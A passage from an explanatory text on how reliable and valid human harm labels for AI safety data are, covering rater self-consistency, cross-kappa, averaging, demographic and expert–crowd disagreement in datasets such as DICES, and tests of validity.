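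*Consistency is Key* also reports an experiment in which 16 online workers relabelled 50 items from each of four data sets after two weeks. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier raters disagreed.

| Question | Two raters agreed | A rater repeated their own label |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
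| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |

People repeated their own labels no more consistently on logic than on offence, so moral disagreement can't fully explain unstable labels. The paper suggests reading the two columns together. Raters who repeat their own labels but disagree with one another probably hold different views. If raters neither repeat their own labels nor agree with one another, the cause is probably an ambiguous or difficult item, or careless raters.

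To check this interpretation, two researchers sorted items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. But their kappa with each other ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks, and their final labels did not explain the agreement figures. The interpretation is still sensible, but the experiment does not support it.

Stability can also help detect agreement that came from discussion. If raters judge each item independently of one another and of their own earlier answers, they can't on average agree with one another more than with themselves. If a team's raters agree with one another on 95% of items but match their own labels from a month earlier on only 75%, they probably shared an influence when they labelled, such as a recent meeting, that has since worn off or changed.

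Someone who knows the categories well may still apply them differently the second time. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven narrative functions. The expert had devised the functions, but when they repeated the work five weeks to ten months later, their new labels matched the old ones with a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29. The boundaries between segments were more consistent, at 0.47 to 0.73. The study covers one person and an unusual task, but some harm categories also have little definition beyond a name.

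### Similar prompts as a substitute

Preference data sets seldom contain repeated items, so *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for near-repeats in two data sets. In PRISM, people score models' responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, then collected similar pairs that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart.

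By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. In an appendix that uses a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, the rate is 55%, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are included.

Many of these pairs are not fair substitutes for repeated items. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. Someone who gives different scores to different responses may simply prefer one. When the researchers also required the same model, 44 pairs remained. Some of these show real instability. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But 18 of the 44 were greetings, thanks and the like, which are weak evidence about judgments of harm. And because the researchers selected all 44 for their large gaps, these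 pairs can't be used to estimate how often people repeat a score.

PluriHarms never shows the same rater an identical item twice. Its 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of those pairs to be equivalent and considered one prompt more harmful in each of the other four. For example, one prompt asks how a named school records and shares grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps on pupils. According to the appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings came from people who scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which the researchers class as the consistent response.

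The three equivalent pairs give a better estimate. Raters' two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. The least consistent results came from two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person rated 100 and 0. But the average ratings also differed, at 80 and 65. Random slips would have left the averages about equal, so the difference in wording must have shifted raters' scores in a similar way. One prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output, and some raters may have thought the second sounded more like engineering.

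Similar prompts can therefore replace repeated ones only after someone has checked that they ask for the same thing. Even then, a difference in labels could reflect the change in wording, unstable labelling, or both.

### Would removing inconsistent raters change the labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They measured inconsistency differently for this result. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, the researchers then divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the average variance of random sets of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores varied as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

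This ratio can mislead because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose half the prompts in a data set are about cooking, a quarter ask for help building a weapon, and a quarter are harmless questions about the history of weapons. One rater gives every weapons prompt 90 and every cooking prompt 10. Another gives 90 only to the requests for help building a weapon, and 10 to everything else. The first rater has a ratio of 0 on weapons and looks perfectly consistent. The second has a ratio of about 1.3 and looks worse than random, even if they would repeat every score a year later.

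The second rater also gives lower scores on average, 30 compared with 50. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the other half, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that unstable raters are more permissive. But the same pattern could arise, as it does in the imaginary pair, because some people judge the topic and others judge the request.

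To simulate majority votes, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters from the whole group, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half. Compared with the whole group, the majority label changed on 17 prompts with the more consistent half and on 11 with the less consistent half. A further weakness is that the appendix doesn't explain how the 18.6% follows from these counts, or report how many labels would change with a random half. Some would, because the majority label on a close call depends on which five raters are drawn.

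The result is a good reason not to rely on five raters for borderline prompts. It is much weaker evidence that removing "inconsistent" raters makes harm labels more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out those raters would improve a reward model.

### New raters, different labels

New raters provide a stronger test because they don't share the first group's habits. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had six university students relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, the data published with the *WildGuard* classifier. The students could not see the original labels. They gave 27.5% of the prompts a different label, changing 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

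The relabelled prompts were hard cases, so this result doesn't mean that more than a quarter of WildGuardMix is mislabelled. The researchers had trained three classifiers on a small part of the data and selected prompts to which these gave an average probability of harm between 35% and 65%. An appendix instead describes them as a classifier's errors, which would also be hard cases. Of the selected prompts, 70% were adversarial, meaning that they used a ruse such as a fictional setting.

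The comparison is also between students and GPT-4, which had labelled this part of WildGuardMix, rather than between two groups of people. *WildGuard* reports that 92% of GPT-4's labels for harmful prompts matched a human majority. Among these hard cases, only 72.5% matched the students' labels. Most of that drop probably comes from the choice of prompts, though a majority vote is also steadier than one student's judgment.

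The students also often disagreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.55 on the 225 prompts that more than one of them labelled. If about half of those prompts were harmful, two students gave different labels roughly 22% of the time. Replacing GPT-4's label with a student's therefore changed the result only a little more often than replacing one student with another would have. The new labels may still be slightly better. A classifier trained on them had an F1 score, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms, of 0.811 on other safety data, compared with 0.800 for one trained on the original labels of the same prompts.

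Random samples give a fairer picture of a whole data set. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark labelled by a language model, had ten people check each item in a random sample. Individual raters matched the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% for models' responses. The raters could see the relevant safety rule, so a missing policy can't explain the mismatches.

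Unanimous labels can change as well. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) describes relabelling items from a data set about whether one sentence follows from another. The new raters' labels varied even on items where the original raters had all agreed. This is unsurprising, because three raters drawn from a large pool will all agree about half the time when 80% of the pool prefers one answer.

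Changing the definition doesn't necessarily improve agreement. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (*Harmful Language Datasets*, 2023) relabelled existing data using alternative definitions and found that agreement remained very inconsistent. They attribute this to the task's subjectivity, but definitions that leave much to the rater's judgment would have the same effect.

In the bilingual hate speech study, the old and new labels each looked sound on their own but often disagreed with each other. The two people who produced the original labels agreed almost perfectly. The majority vote of the 22 new raters was the same in both rounds on 88.4% of the texts (kappa 0.77). But it matched the original labels on only 71.7% (kappa 0.44), although the new raters used the original definition. Translation explains little of the gap, because the match was still only 74.0% for the English versions.

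### Measuring agreement between two collections

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, propose a coefficient for such comparisons, called cross-kappa. It pairs each label from one collection with each label for the same item from the other, and never compares labels within a collection. If one collection has three labels per item and the other has five, each item provides 15 pairs. The formula is

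cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of these pairs that don't match. Expected disagreement is the share that wouldn't match if we paired labels from the two collections regardless of item. For harmful-or-safe labels, it is *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*), where *a* and *b* are the shares of "harmful" labels in the two collections. With one label per item in each collection, cross-kappa is the same as Cohen's kappa.

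One of the two teams that received opposite instructions about crime stories flagged 10% of responses, and the other flagged 30%, including all those the first team flagged. Members of each team agreed perfectly with one another, but the two teams disagreed on 20% of responses. The expected disagreement is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 34%, so cross-kappa is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.34, or 0.41.

Wong and colleagues tested the method on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labelled the same videos on the same platform and with the same template.

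| Emotion | Cities compared | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Adjusted cross-kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Awe | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

For sadness, raters agreed almost as well with people in the other city as with people in their own. For contentment, raters in each city agreed moderately or better among themselves, but their labels had no detectable relation to those from the other city. A researcher with only the Kuala Lumpur data would have seen a kappa of 0.64 and had no reason to doubt that others would reproduce the labels. Raters there may have understood "contentment" differently, read faces differently or shared a local working habit, and cross-kappa can't distinguish these explanations.

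When two collections of labels disagree, a third can show which one is unusual. For contentment, cross-kappa was 0.27 between Mexico City and Budapest, but about zero between Kuala Lumpur and either of them. Kuala Lumpur's labels were therefore the unusual ones, though this doesn't show that they were wrong.

Awe has a low cross-kappa for a different reason. Raters barely agree within each city, which limits how well they can agree with raters in the other. The last column adjusts for this by dividing cross-kappa by the square root of the product of the two within-city kappas. For awe, the result is 0.69 (roughly 0.08 ÷ 0.12, with the inputs rounded), which suggests that the two cities' average labels were fairly similar even though individual raters varied a great deal. With kappas this low, small errors can change the adjusted figure a lot, and Wong and colleagues leave confidence intervals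 for future work. They also call for more tests on very uneven labels, which matters for safety data in which harm is rare.

Developers could use the method without relabelling everything. Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted raters relabel a random subset, with at least two labels per item, then comparing each group's kappa with the cross-kappa. If the ordinary raters agree with one another much more than the trusted raters do, they may have colluded, or the guidelines may have replaced a difficult judgment with an easy one.

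### How reliable is an average?

Many data sets publish an average or a majority vote instead of individual labels. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, point out that the usual coefficients then understate how reproducible the published labels are. For averages of numerical scores, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the improvement. If *r* is the reliability of one rater's scores, the reliability of an average of *k* raters is

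*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.40, the average of five raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.77, because independent errors partly cancel. A reliability of 0.40 means that 40% of the variation in scores comes from something raters respond to in common, and 60% comes from individual error. Averaging five raters' scores leaves the common variation at 40 units but divides the error variation by five, from 60 units to 12. The common part is then 40 of 52 units, or about 77%.

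Wong and Paritosh checked the formula by collecting two new sets of ratings for 353 pairs of words, with 13 people judging how similar each pair was in meaning. Alpha was 0.574 between single ratings from the two sets and 0.940 between the averages of 13. The formula's estimates were close to the observed values even when they used only two ratings per pair.

The formula doesn't apply directly to majority votes on whether a response is harmful, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for such votes. A developer would therefore still need votes from a second panel.

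High reliability for an average is weak evidence that the instructions are good. Even if one rater's reliability were only 0.05, the average of 76 raters' labels would have a reliability of 0.80. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures, because the single-rater figure describes the labelling process and the averaged figure describes the data that people will use.

Averaging also does not remove an error that all the raters share. In the example with a reliability of 0.40, suppose that half of the 40 common units reflects how harmful the responses are, and the other half reflects a shared tendency to judge rude responses as more harmful, even though rudeness is unrelated to actual harm.

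| Raters averaged | Variation from harm | Variation from rudeness | Individual error | Reliability | Share of variation from harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 0.77 | 38% |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 3 | 0.93 | 47% |
| Very many | 20 | 20 | almost 0 | almost 1 | 50% |

As individual error shrinks, the average becomes a better measure of harm, but harm can never account for more than half of the variation in the average, because rudeness always contributes as much. Reliability meanwhile approaches 1, because it measures everything the raters have in common, including their shared error.

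Relabelling reveals a shared error only if the new raters don't share it. In the children's medicine example, a thousand more people who didn't know the right doses would also mark the politely worded overdoses safe. Both cross-kappa and the reliability of the averages would be close to perfect. Two pharmacists could agree completely with each other and still have a cross-kappa slightly below zero with everyone else.

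## Whose agreement is being measured?

An agreement coefficient describes only the people who gave the labels, so the thousand laypeople and the two pharmacists would each have near-perfect agreement within their own group. If the people labeling share a background, they may agree where the public doesn't. Suppose 90% of one half of the public considers a joke about a religion harmful, and 90% of the other half considers it safe. Two people from the same half agree 82% of the time, two from different halves agree 18% of the time, and two people drawn at random from the whole public agree 50% of the time. Even without a screening test that narrows the pool, a developer that recruits in one town may hire almost entirely from one half and report agreement close to 82%.

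### A hundred raters for every conversation

Most data sets can't show whether this has happened, because they have three to five raters per item and don't record who the raters were. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes one that can. Its more detailed part is DICES-350, the safety data set mentioned earlier, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers recruited raters in the United States in roughly equal numbers from 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, and each rater judged all 350 conversations. Excluding the suspected spammers, there were 104 raters: 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Because the pool was balanced this way, its majority view is not an estimate of what most Americans think.

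Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A "yes" to any question made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". So two raters can agree that a conversation is unsafe even if one objected to medical advice and the other to a political remark. Of the overall verdicts, 61% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

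Which ethnic group agreed most depends on the statistic. Latino raters agreed significantly more than other groups when agreement was measured by a reliability coefficient. White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when it was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. One likely reason is that White raters answered "safe" more often than others. That raises the share choosing the most popular answer but does little to raise the reliability coefficient, which is corrected for chance agreement.

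### The "lynching tree"

In one conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024), in *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, report that 61 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. Among White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters.

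If we count "unsure" as not flagging the reply, those shares give the chance that two raters match:

| Pair of raters | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both White | 0.36² + 0.64² | 54% |
| Both Black | 0.70² + 0.30² | 58% |
| One of each | 0.36 × 0.70 + 0.64 × 0.30 | 44% |

Raters within each group agree with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance, but the two groups lean in opposite directions. Someone who saw only the first two figures might miss this and blame the low agreement on vague instructions. A majority of three White raters would call the reply unsafe about 30% of the time, and a majority of three Black raters about 78% of the time. The final label from such a small panel therefore depends heavily on who is on it.

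Agreement statistics are insensitive to such differences. The average agreement within two groups exceeds the agreement between them by the square of the difference in their flag rates. Here that is 0.34², or about 12 percentage points. If the flag rates differed by 10 points, agreement between the groups would be only one point lower than the average agreement within them. A developer who wants to know whether groups judge an item differently should therefore compare how often each group flags it, rather than look for a drop in agreement.

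The 34-point gap is imprecise. With 25 and 23 raters in the two groups, a standard 95% interval runs from about 7 to 60 points. Homan and colleagues also chose this conversation as an illustration, and a few of the 350 conversations would show a gap this wide by chance even if the two groups judged everything alike. The history of lynching makes chance a less likely explanation here than for a randomly chosen conversation. There is also some doubt about the figures, because *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) gives 44% and 71% for the same conversation, which would put agreement between the groups at 47%.

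### How much a rater's group explains

To look for a wider pattern, Homan and colleagues added 990 conversations that people in the United States and India had rated, for a total of 101,286 verdicts. They used multilevel models, which account for some raters flagging more than others and some conversations attracting more flags than others. They tested whether adding the raters' age, gender, ethnicity and education improved the models' predictions.

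The model accounted for 58.8% of the variation in verdicts using only the personal and conversation tendencies, and 60.4% once demographic traits were added. Each rater's personal tendency already includes whatever they share with their group, so the 1.6-point rise can understate how much demographics explain. In the model with demographic traits, those traits and the round of data collection accounted for 28% by themselves, but the rounds used different conversations, so that figure doesn't isolate demographics. Still, knowing the particular rater and conversation explained far more of the variation than knowing the rater's group.

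Ethnicity had no clear effect by itself, but it mattered in combination with other traits. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Younger raters flagged more than older ones overall, but even a strong average tendency can reverse on a particular item. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the analysis, reports that 67% of the oldest group called the "lynching tree" conversation unsafe, compared with 55% of the youngest.

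Estimates for small groups are often too imprecise to use. The data include ten Indigenous raters, from very different peoples. Those with no more than a high school education were an estimated 3.1 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe, but the interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7, which is too wide to justify changing a safety policy.

Some of the variation also comes from raters changing their own answers, as in the relabelling studies. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) examined 19 people who had rated some of the 990 conversations in two separate rounds. Eleven contradicted themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times, counting each of 25 questions separately.

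Group differences are still important, because a trait that explains little across 1,340 conversations can matter a great deal in the few about lynching. But these findings are a reason not to treat one Black rater, or one woman, as speaking for the whole group. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) makes the related point that demographics are only a proxy for who the raters are.

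### What experts flagged and the crowd didn't

DICES-350 also has gold labels from in-house trust-and-safety experts, the people who write guidelines for raters. One expert labeled each conversation and a pool of five others checked the result. By design, half the conversations had the gold label "unsafe". Wang and colleagues compared these labels with the majority vote of the 104 raters, whom they call the crowd:

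| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Crowd majority: safe** | 46% | 30% |
| **Crowd majority: unsafe** | 4% | 20% |

The experts and the crowd disagreed on 34% of conversations, nearly always because the experts flagged something that the crowd passed. The crowd flagged only 40% of the conversations that the experts flagged, while the experts flagged 83% of the crowd's. This suggests that the experts mostly had a lower threshold for flagging. Kappa between the majority vote and the gold labels works out at 0.32. Cross-kappa, which compares individual raters with the gold labels, was 0.20.

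But the two sides also looked for different things. Experts cited bias about inherited attributes, such as ethnicity, about twice as often as the crowd (24.6% against 11.6%), and bias about gender or sexuality about four times as often (11.5% against 2.8%). The crowd more often cited harmful advice and "bot derogation", in which the chatbot goes along with a user's abuse of it. They cited company policy at similar rates, but often for different conversations (the correlation was only 0.39).

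In one conversation, a user asks why Asian people are "so scrawny", and the chatbot says it may not be the best one to ask and asks why the user wants to know. The experts flagged this as bias, but 70 of the 104 raters called it safe. In another, a user celebrates the Fourth of July with fireworks and the chatbot joins in. The experts flagged this as a discussion of regulated goods. Few people would think of that without knowing the company's policy, especially as American fireworks laws vary by state.

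A more diverse crowd would not have reproduced the experts' gold labels. Cross-kappa with those labels was 0.16 for White raters and between 0.20 and 0.22 for every other ethnic group, so agreement with the experts was low in all groups. Age and gender also made little difference.

Wang and colleagues argue that this reflects a difference in expertise and shouldn't count as the crowd's error. Experts know the institution's policies, and ordinary raters know how harm feels in their own lives. They suggest building gold labels from both, with experts judging policy questions and the crowd judging broader social ones. To support the value of lived experience, they cite a study in which community members spotted gang-related items that trained social work students had missed. The DICES results are weaker support, because the experts saw more bias than the crowd on gender and ethnicity, where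 we might expect lived experience to help most. The experts may have been applying a policy or noticing something most people overlook. The data set includes no information about their backgrounds, which might have helped explain the difference.

Some questions call for expertise, such as the right dose of a child's medicine or whether a comment breaks a detailed policy. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), researchers checked 500 labels from trained policy raters. They disputed at most 2% of the labels marking a comment as a violation and 8% of those marking one as acceptable. Even the disputed labels may be correct, because the raters, unlike the researchers, had seen the page around each comment.

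If a developer instead claims that most users would find a response acceptable, the opinions of five specialists are poor evidence, even if they agree closely.

### Same values, different question

Two groups may give different labels because they understood the question or the material differently, even if they have the same values. Survey researchers call a measure non-invariant when people with the same underlying view tend to answer differently depending on their group.

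The "lynching tree" figures could reflect different interpretations of the user's message or different values. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people in both groups would object to a chatbot encouraging a lynching, and nobody would object to it encouraging a visit to a memorial. If 40% of White raters and 78% of Black raters think the user means violence, then 36% and 70% will flag the reply, which matches the observed shares even though both groups have the same values. Alternatively, everyone may have understood the user the same way, and Black raters may have been less willing to accept the reply.

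No agreement coefficient can distinguish these explanations, because they produce the same labels. They call for different remedies, though. If raters read the scene differently, adding a sentence about what the user was planning would close the gap. If they have different standards, the gap would remain and the developer would have to decide which standard to apply. Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters are more sensitive to lynching because of generations of racial violence, but that history could affect how people read the scene as well as how they judge it.

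The international ratings show hints of the same problem. The researchers thought South Asian women may have lacked the cultural context for some of the conversations on which they differed most from other raters. The women's labels on those conversations may partly measure familiarity with American life.

### What raters write when someone asks

Written reasons can show which question a rater was answering. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people each rate about 50 AI-generated images, along with the prompts that produced them. The raters came from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity and left 5,372 optional comments.

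Many raters judged something other than the harm in the image. Although the instructions were to concentrate on the image, some also judged the prompt, and one wrote that the image wasn't harmful "but the prompt definitely is". Others treated technical flaws as harm. One took the distortion in an image as a sign of pain, while another dismissed a distorted face in a different image as harmless. An image made from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping" received 28 votes for "violent" and four for "not harmful". Some commenters saw a man covered in blood, and others pointed out that it was paint, according to the prompt. These people may have disagreed only about what the image showed, and not about whether blood is disturbing.

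The comments show that individuals answered different questions, but not that one demographic group favoured a particular reading. For evidence about groups, the ratings are more useful. Raters scored each image from 0 to 4 twice, once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful others would find it:

| Raters | "How harmful do you find this?" | "How harmful would others find this?" |
|---|---|---|
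| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |

The gap between Black and White raters is 0.39 on the first question and 0.19 on the second. If a task asked only "How harmful is this?", raters would have to decide for themselves whose reaction counts. The gap would be 0.05 if White raters thought about others and Black raters about themselves, and 0.53 if they did the reverse. The same people with the same opinions could therefore appear to agree or to differ sharply, depending on how each group interpreted the question.

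Wang and colleagues also tested whether women gave higher scores because many of the images showed women in sexual or stereotyped ways. When they left out the 350 sexual and gender-related pairs, men and women still differed about as much in the gap between their two scores. A similar test for race and nationality gave a similar result. So these differences don't seem to arise because people react most strongly to images of their own group.

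The reasons raters write down are limited evidence. A third of the raters left no comments, and people may write a justification that had little to do with their choice. Sorting thousands of comments by machine is also unreliable. The researchers used GPT-4o to detect moral language, and in a test it missed more than half of the examples of every type.

### Larger and more international pools

Several newer projects collect judgments from more varied raters. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) presents DIVE, a data set in which a large pool of raters with overlapping demographic traits gave feedback on 1,000 image prompts. It reports that groups differ significantly in what they consider harmful, and that these differences vary with context. Its design is so similar to that of the image study above that the two may share ratings, so it may not be independent confirmation. *DIASAFETY-CC* (Ajayi,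 Arcan and Buitelaar, 2025) compares safety labels for English dialogues by the rater's country. It also collects raters' reasons, which should help separate differences in values from different readings of the dialogue.

Two projects from 2026 cover many languages, but they support different conclusions. In *BabelSafe*, which has 13 language settings, individual raters matched the labels for models' responses 72.6% of the time, while the majority of the ten raters matched them 82.7% of the time. If whole language groups had rejected the labels, their majorities would have rejected them too, so much of the mismatch came from individual raters.

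*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) has 15 submissions covering 11 languages. Respondents endorsed 78.2% of the supplied labels and rejected 11.3%. If each submission covered one language, at least seven languages had a single rater, so nobody could distinguish that rater's personal views from views shared by other speakers. The paper rightly warns that its figures are not estimates for any population.

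Measuring group differences well takes many more people than this. A developer needs about 96 raters from a group to estimate, within 10 percentage points, the share of that group that would flag an item. With about 23, as in DICES, the margin is about 20 points. Achieving the 10-point margin for all 12 of DICES's combinations of age and ethnicity would take more than 1,100 raters for every conversation.

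Homan and colleagues recommend having more raters judge fewer items when money is short. A developer could have a small mixed panel label everything, then send large groups the items whose subject matter or split votes suggest that raters' backgrounds may matter. It should also send them a random sample of the rest, including items on which the panel was unanimous, because a few raters can agree on an item that would divide a larger group. For example, three White raters would all have passed the "lynching tree" reply about a quarter of the time.

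## What evidence beyond agreement shows that a label measures harm?

Large panels from every group can show how many people call a response harmful, but not whether it would hurt anyone. Showing harm requires evidence of validity. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, distinguishes data, claim and warrant. The data are the items a model passed or failed. The claim is that a model with a higher score refuses harmful requests more consistently, and the warrant is whatever justifies inferring the claim from the data. With harm labels, the data are the raters' answers and the claim is that the flagged responses are the dangerous ones. Agreement describes the raters' answers but doesn't justify inferring the claim from them.

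### Five sources of bad labels

Harvey and colleagues identified five reasons labels go wrong by reviewing 132 publications on labelling quality and interviewing ten people who had worked on labelling projects. All ten interviewees were researchers in North America, so full-time raters might have described different problems. The repairs in this table come from Harvey and colleagues, but the examples are invented.

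| Source | Example with a harm label | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A tired rater flags a correct but curt answer, although the instructions say to ignore tone | Retrain the rater, give feedback or remove them |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't say whether crimes in fiction count | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Impossibility | The rater sees the reply "Yes, take two" but not the question | Show more of the conversation or drop the item |
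| Subjectivity | Raters have different views about a joke on religion | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Identity | A developer wants teenagers' reactions, but a worker pastes the items into a chatbot | Replace the rater |

Any of these can lower agreement, and the coefficient doesn't show which one did. The wrong fix can be useless or unfair. Neither retraining nor dismissing a rater will clarify what "two" refers to. Yet Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated nearly all low agreement as error and refused to pay for large amounts of work.

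Giving raters an extra answer such as "can't tell from this text" helps separate items that are impossible to label from unclear instructions. Asking the same raters again later can help identify differences of opinion. The suggested fix for subjectivity suits a developer who wants to enforce a policy, but not one who wants to know what people think.

Several interviewees knew that high agreement doesn't make labels correct, but pursued it anyway because outsiders expected to see it. Harvey and colleagues recommend testing several kinds of validity in addition to agreement.

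### Does the definition cover the harm?

Labels have content validity if they cover the whole concept they are meant to measure. To test this for harmful financial advice, a developer could ask consumer lawyers and debt counsellors, before showing them the guidelines, to list the ways a response might hurt someone. If they list fraud, hidden fees and unaffordable loans, and the guidelines mention only fraud, raters could agree perfectly while marking most harmful responses as safe. One team in the interviews did something similar with its codebook, having people who knew the relevant theories score each label for clarity, concision, practicality and fit with the theory.

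Gaps in content can be hard to see in overall figures. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, put harmful questions to five models and had three automated classifiers judge the answers. The classifiers flagged similar shares overall, but not of each type of harm:

| Type of harm | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
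| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |

ShieldGemma checks text against four policies, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. None of them is mainly about money, which probably explains why it flagged almost no fraud. A researcher who used only ShieldGemma might conclude that the models rarely help fraudsters.

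Teams can also lose information when they try to improve agreement. One interviewee had labeled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Lawyers and witnesses interrupt each other, so the team struggled to decide whether an exchange should count once or three times. They switched to longer passages, expecting agreement to rise. But a stereotype that a lawyer repeated three times then counted only once, even though repetition makes it more influential. Similarly, if a developer labels whole conversations instead of single replies, raters may agree more, but their labels no longer show whether a chatbot encouraged self-harm once or ten times.

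### Can raters tell harmful from rude?

Discriminant validity means that labels are not too closely tied to something they shouldn't measure. The raters in the children's medicine example lacked it completely, because they flagged answers for being curt. A small experiment would have exposed them. A pharmacist picks 50 answers with a correct dose and 50 with a dangerous one. An editor then writes a polite and a curt version of each, leaving the medical content alone, and each rater sees only one version of any answer. Suppose raters flag these shares:

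| | Polite version | Curt version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose | 50% | 90% |
| Correct dose | 5% | 45% |

Changing the dose from correct to dangerous raises the share flagged by 45 percentage points, and changing the tone from polite to curt raises it by 40. These labels measure rudeness almost as much as danger. If they measured only danger, changing the tone would not affect the share flagged.

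A developer can test whether a sensitive subject influences raters by taking responses that experts have already judged harmless and comparing how often raters flag them on each subject. If raters flag 30% of the harmless responses about suicide prevention and 3% of those about cooking, the label partly measures the subject. The comparison has to use harmless responses because dangerous ones are probably more common on sensitive subjects, which would also raise the flag rate. Editing an answer about suicide into one about cooking wouldn't isolate the subject's influence, because the edit would also change how dangerous the answer is.

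Researchers can also check whether labeled data contain information that they shouldn't. Harvey and colleagues describe a study of language benchmarks in which a model could identify which worker had written an example, a sign that the data had captured the workers' habits. For harm labels, a developer could test how well a simple model predicts the flags from a response's length alone.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for similar problems in whole benchmarks by comparing how 56 of them ranked 53 models. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore improve its BBQ score by building a model that reasons better, whether or not the model is less biased. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when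 they release a model.

### Do severity ratings track consequences?

Labels have predictive validity if they predict something else they should be related to. Some of the interviewees considered labels valid if they could train an accurate model on them, but labels can pass that test without measuring harm. A classifier trained on the labels in the children's medicine example would learn to detect curtness and then predict the same raters' other labels almost perfectly.

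Ideally, developers would check whether labels predict injuries, but they can't wait for people to follow dangerous advice and seldom find out when someone does. They can reasonably compare the labels with independent expert estimates of harm instead. For example, if raters give medical answers a severity score from 0 to 4, poison specialists who have seen neither the scores nor the guidelines can estimate how many of 1,000 people who followed each answer would need hospital treatment.

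| Raters' severity score | Specialists' average estimate per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 60 |

In this invented result, the scores broadly track the consequences, but answers scored 2 are as dangerous as those scored 3. A developer who blocks only answers scoring 3 or more would let the 2s through. A high weighted kappa would not have revealed the problem, because raters might have distinguished 2 from 3 very consistently, for instance by counting warnings.

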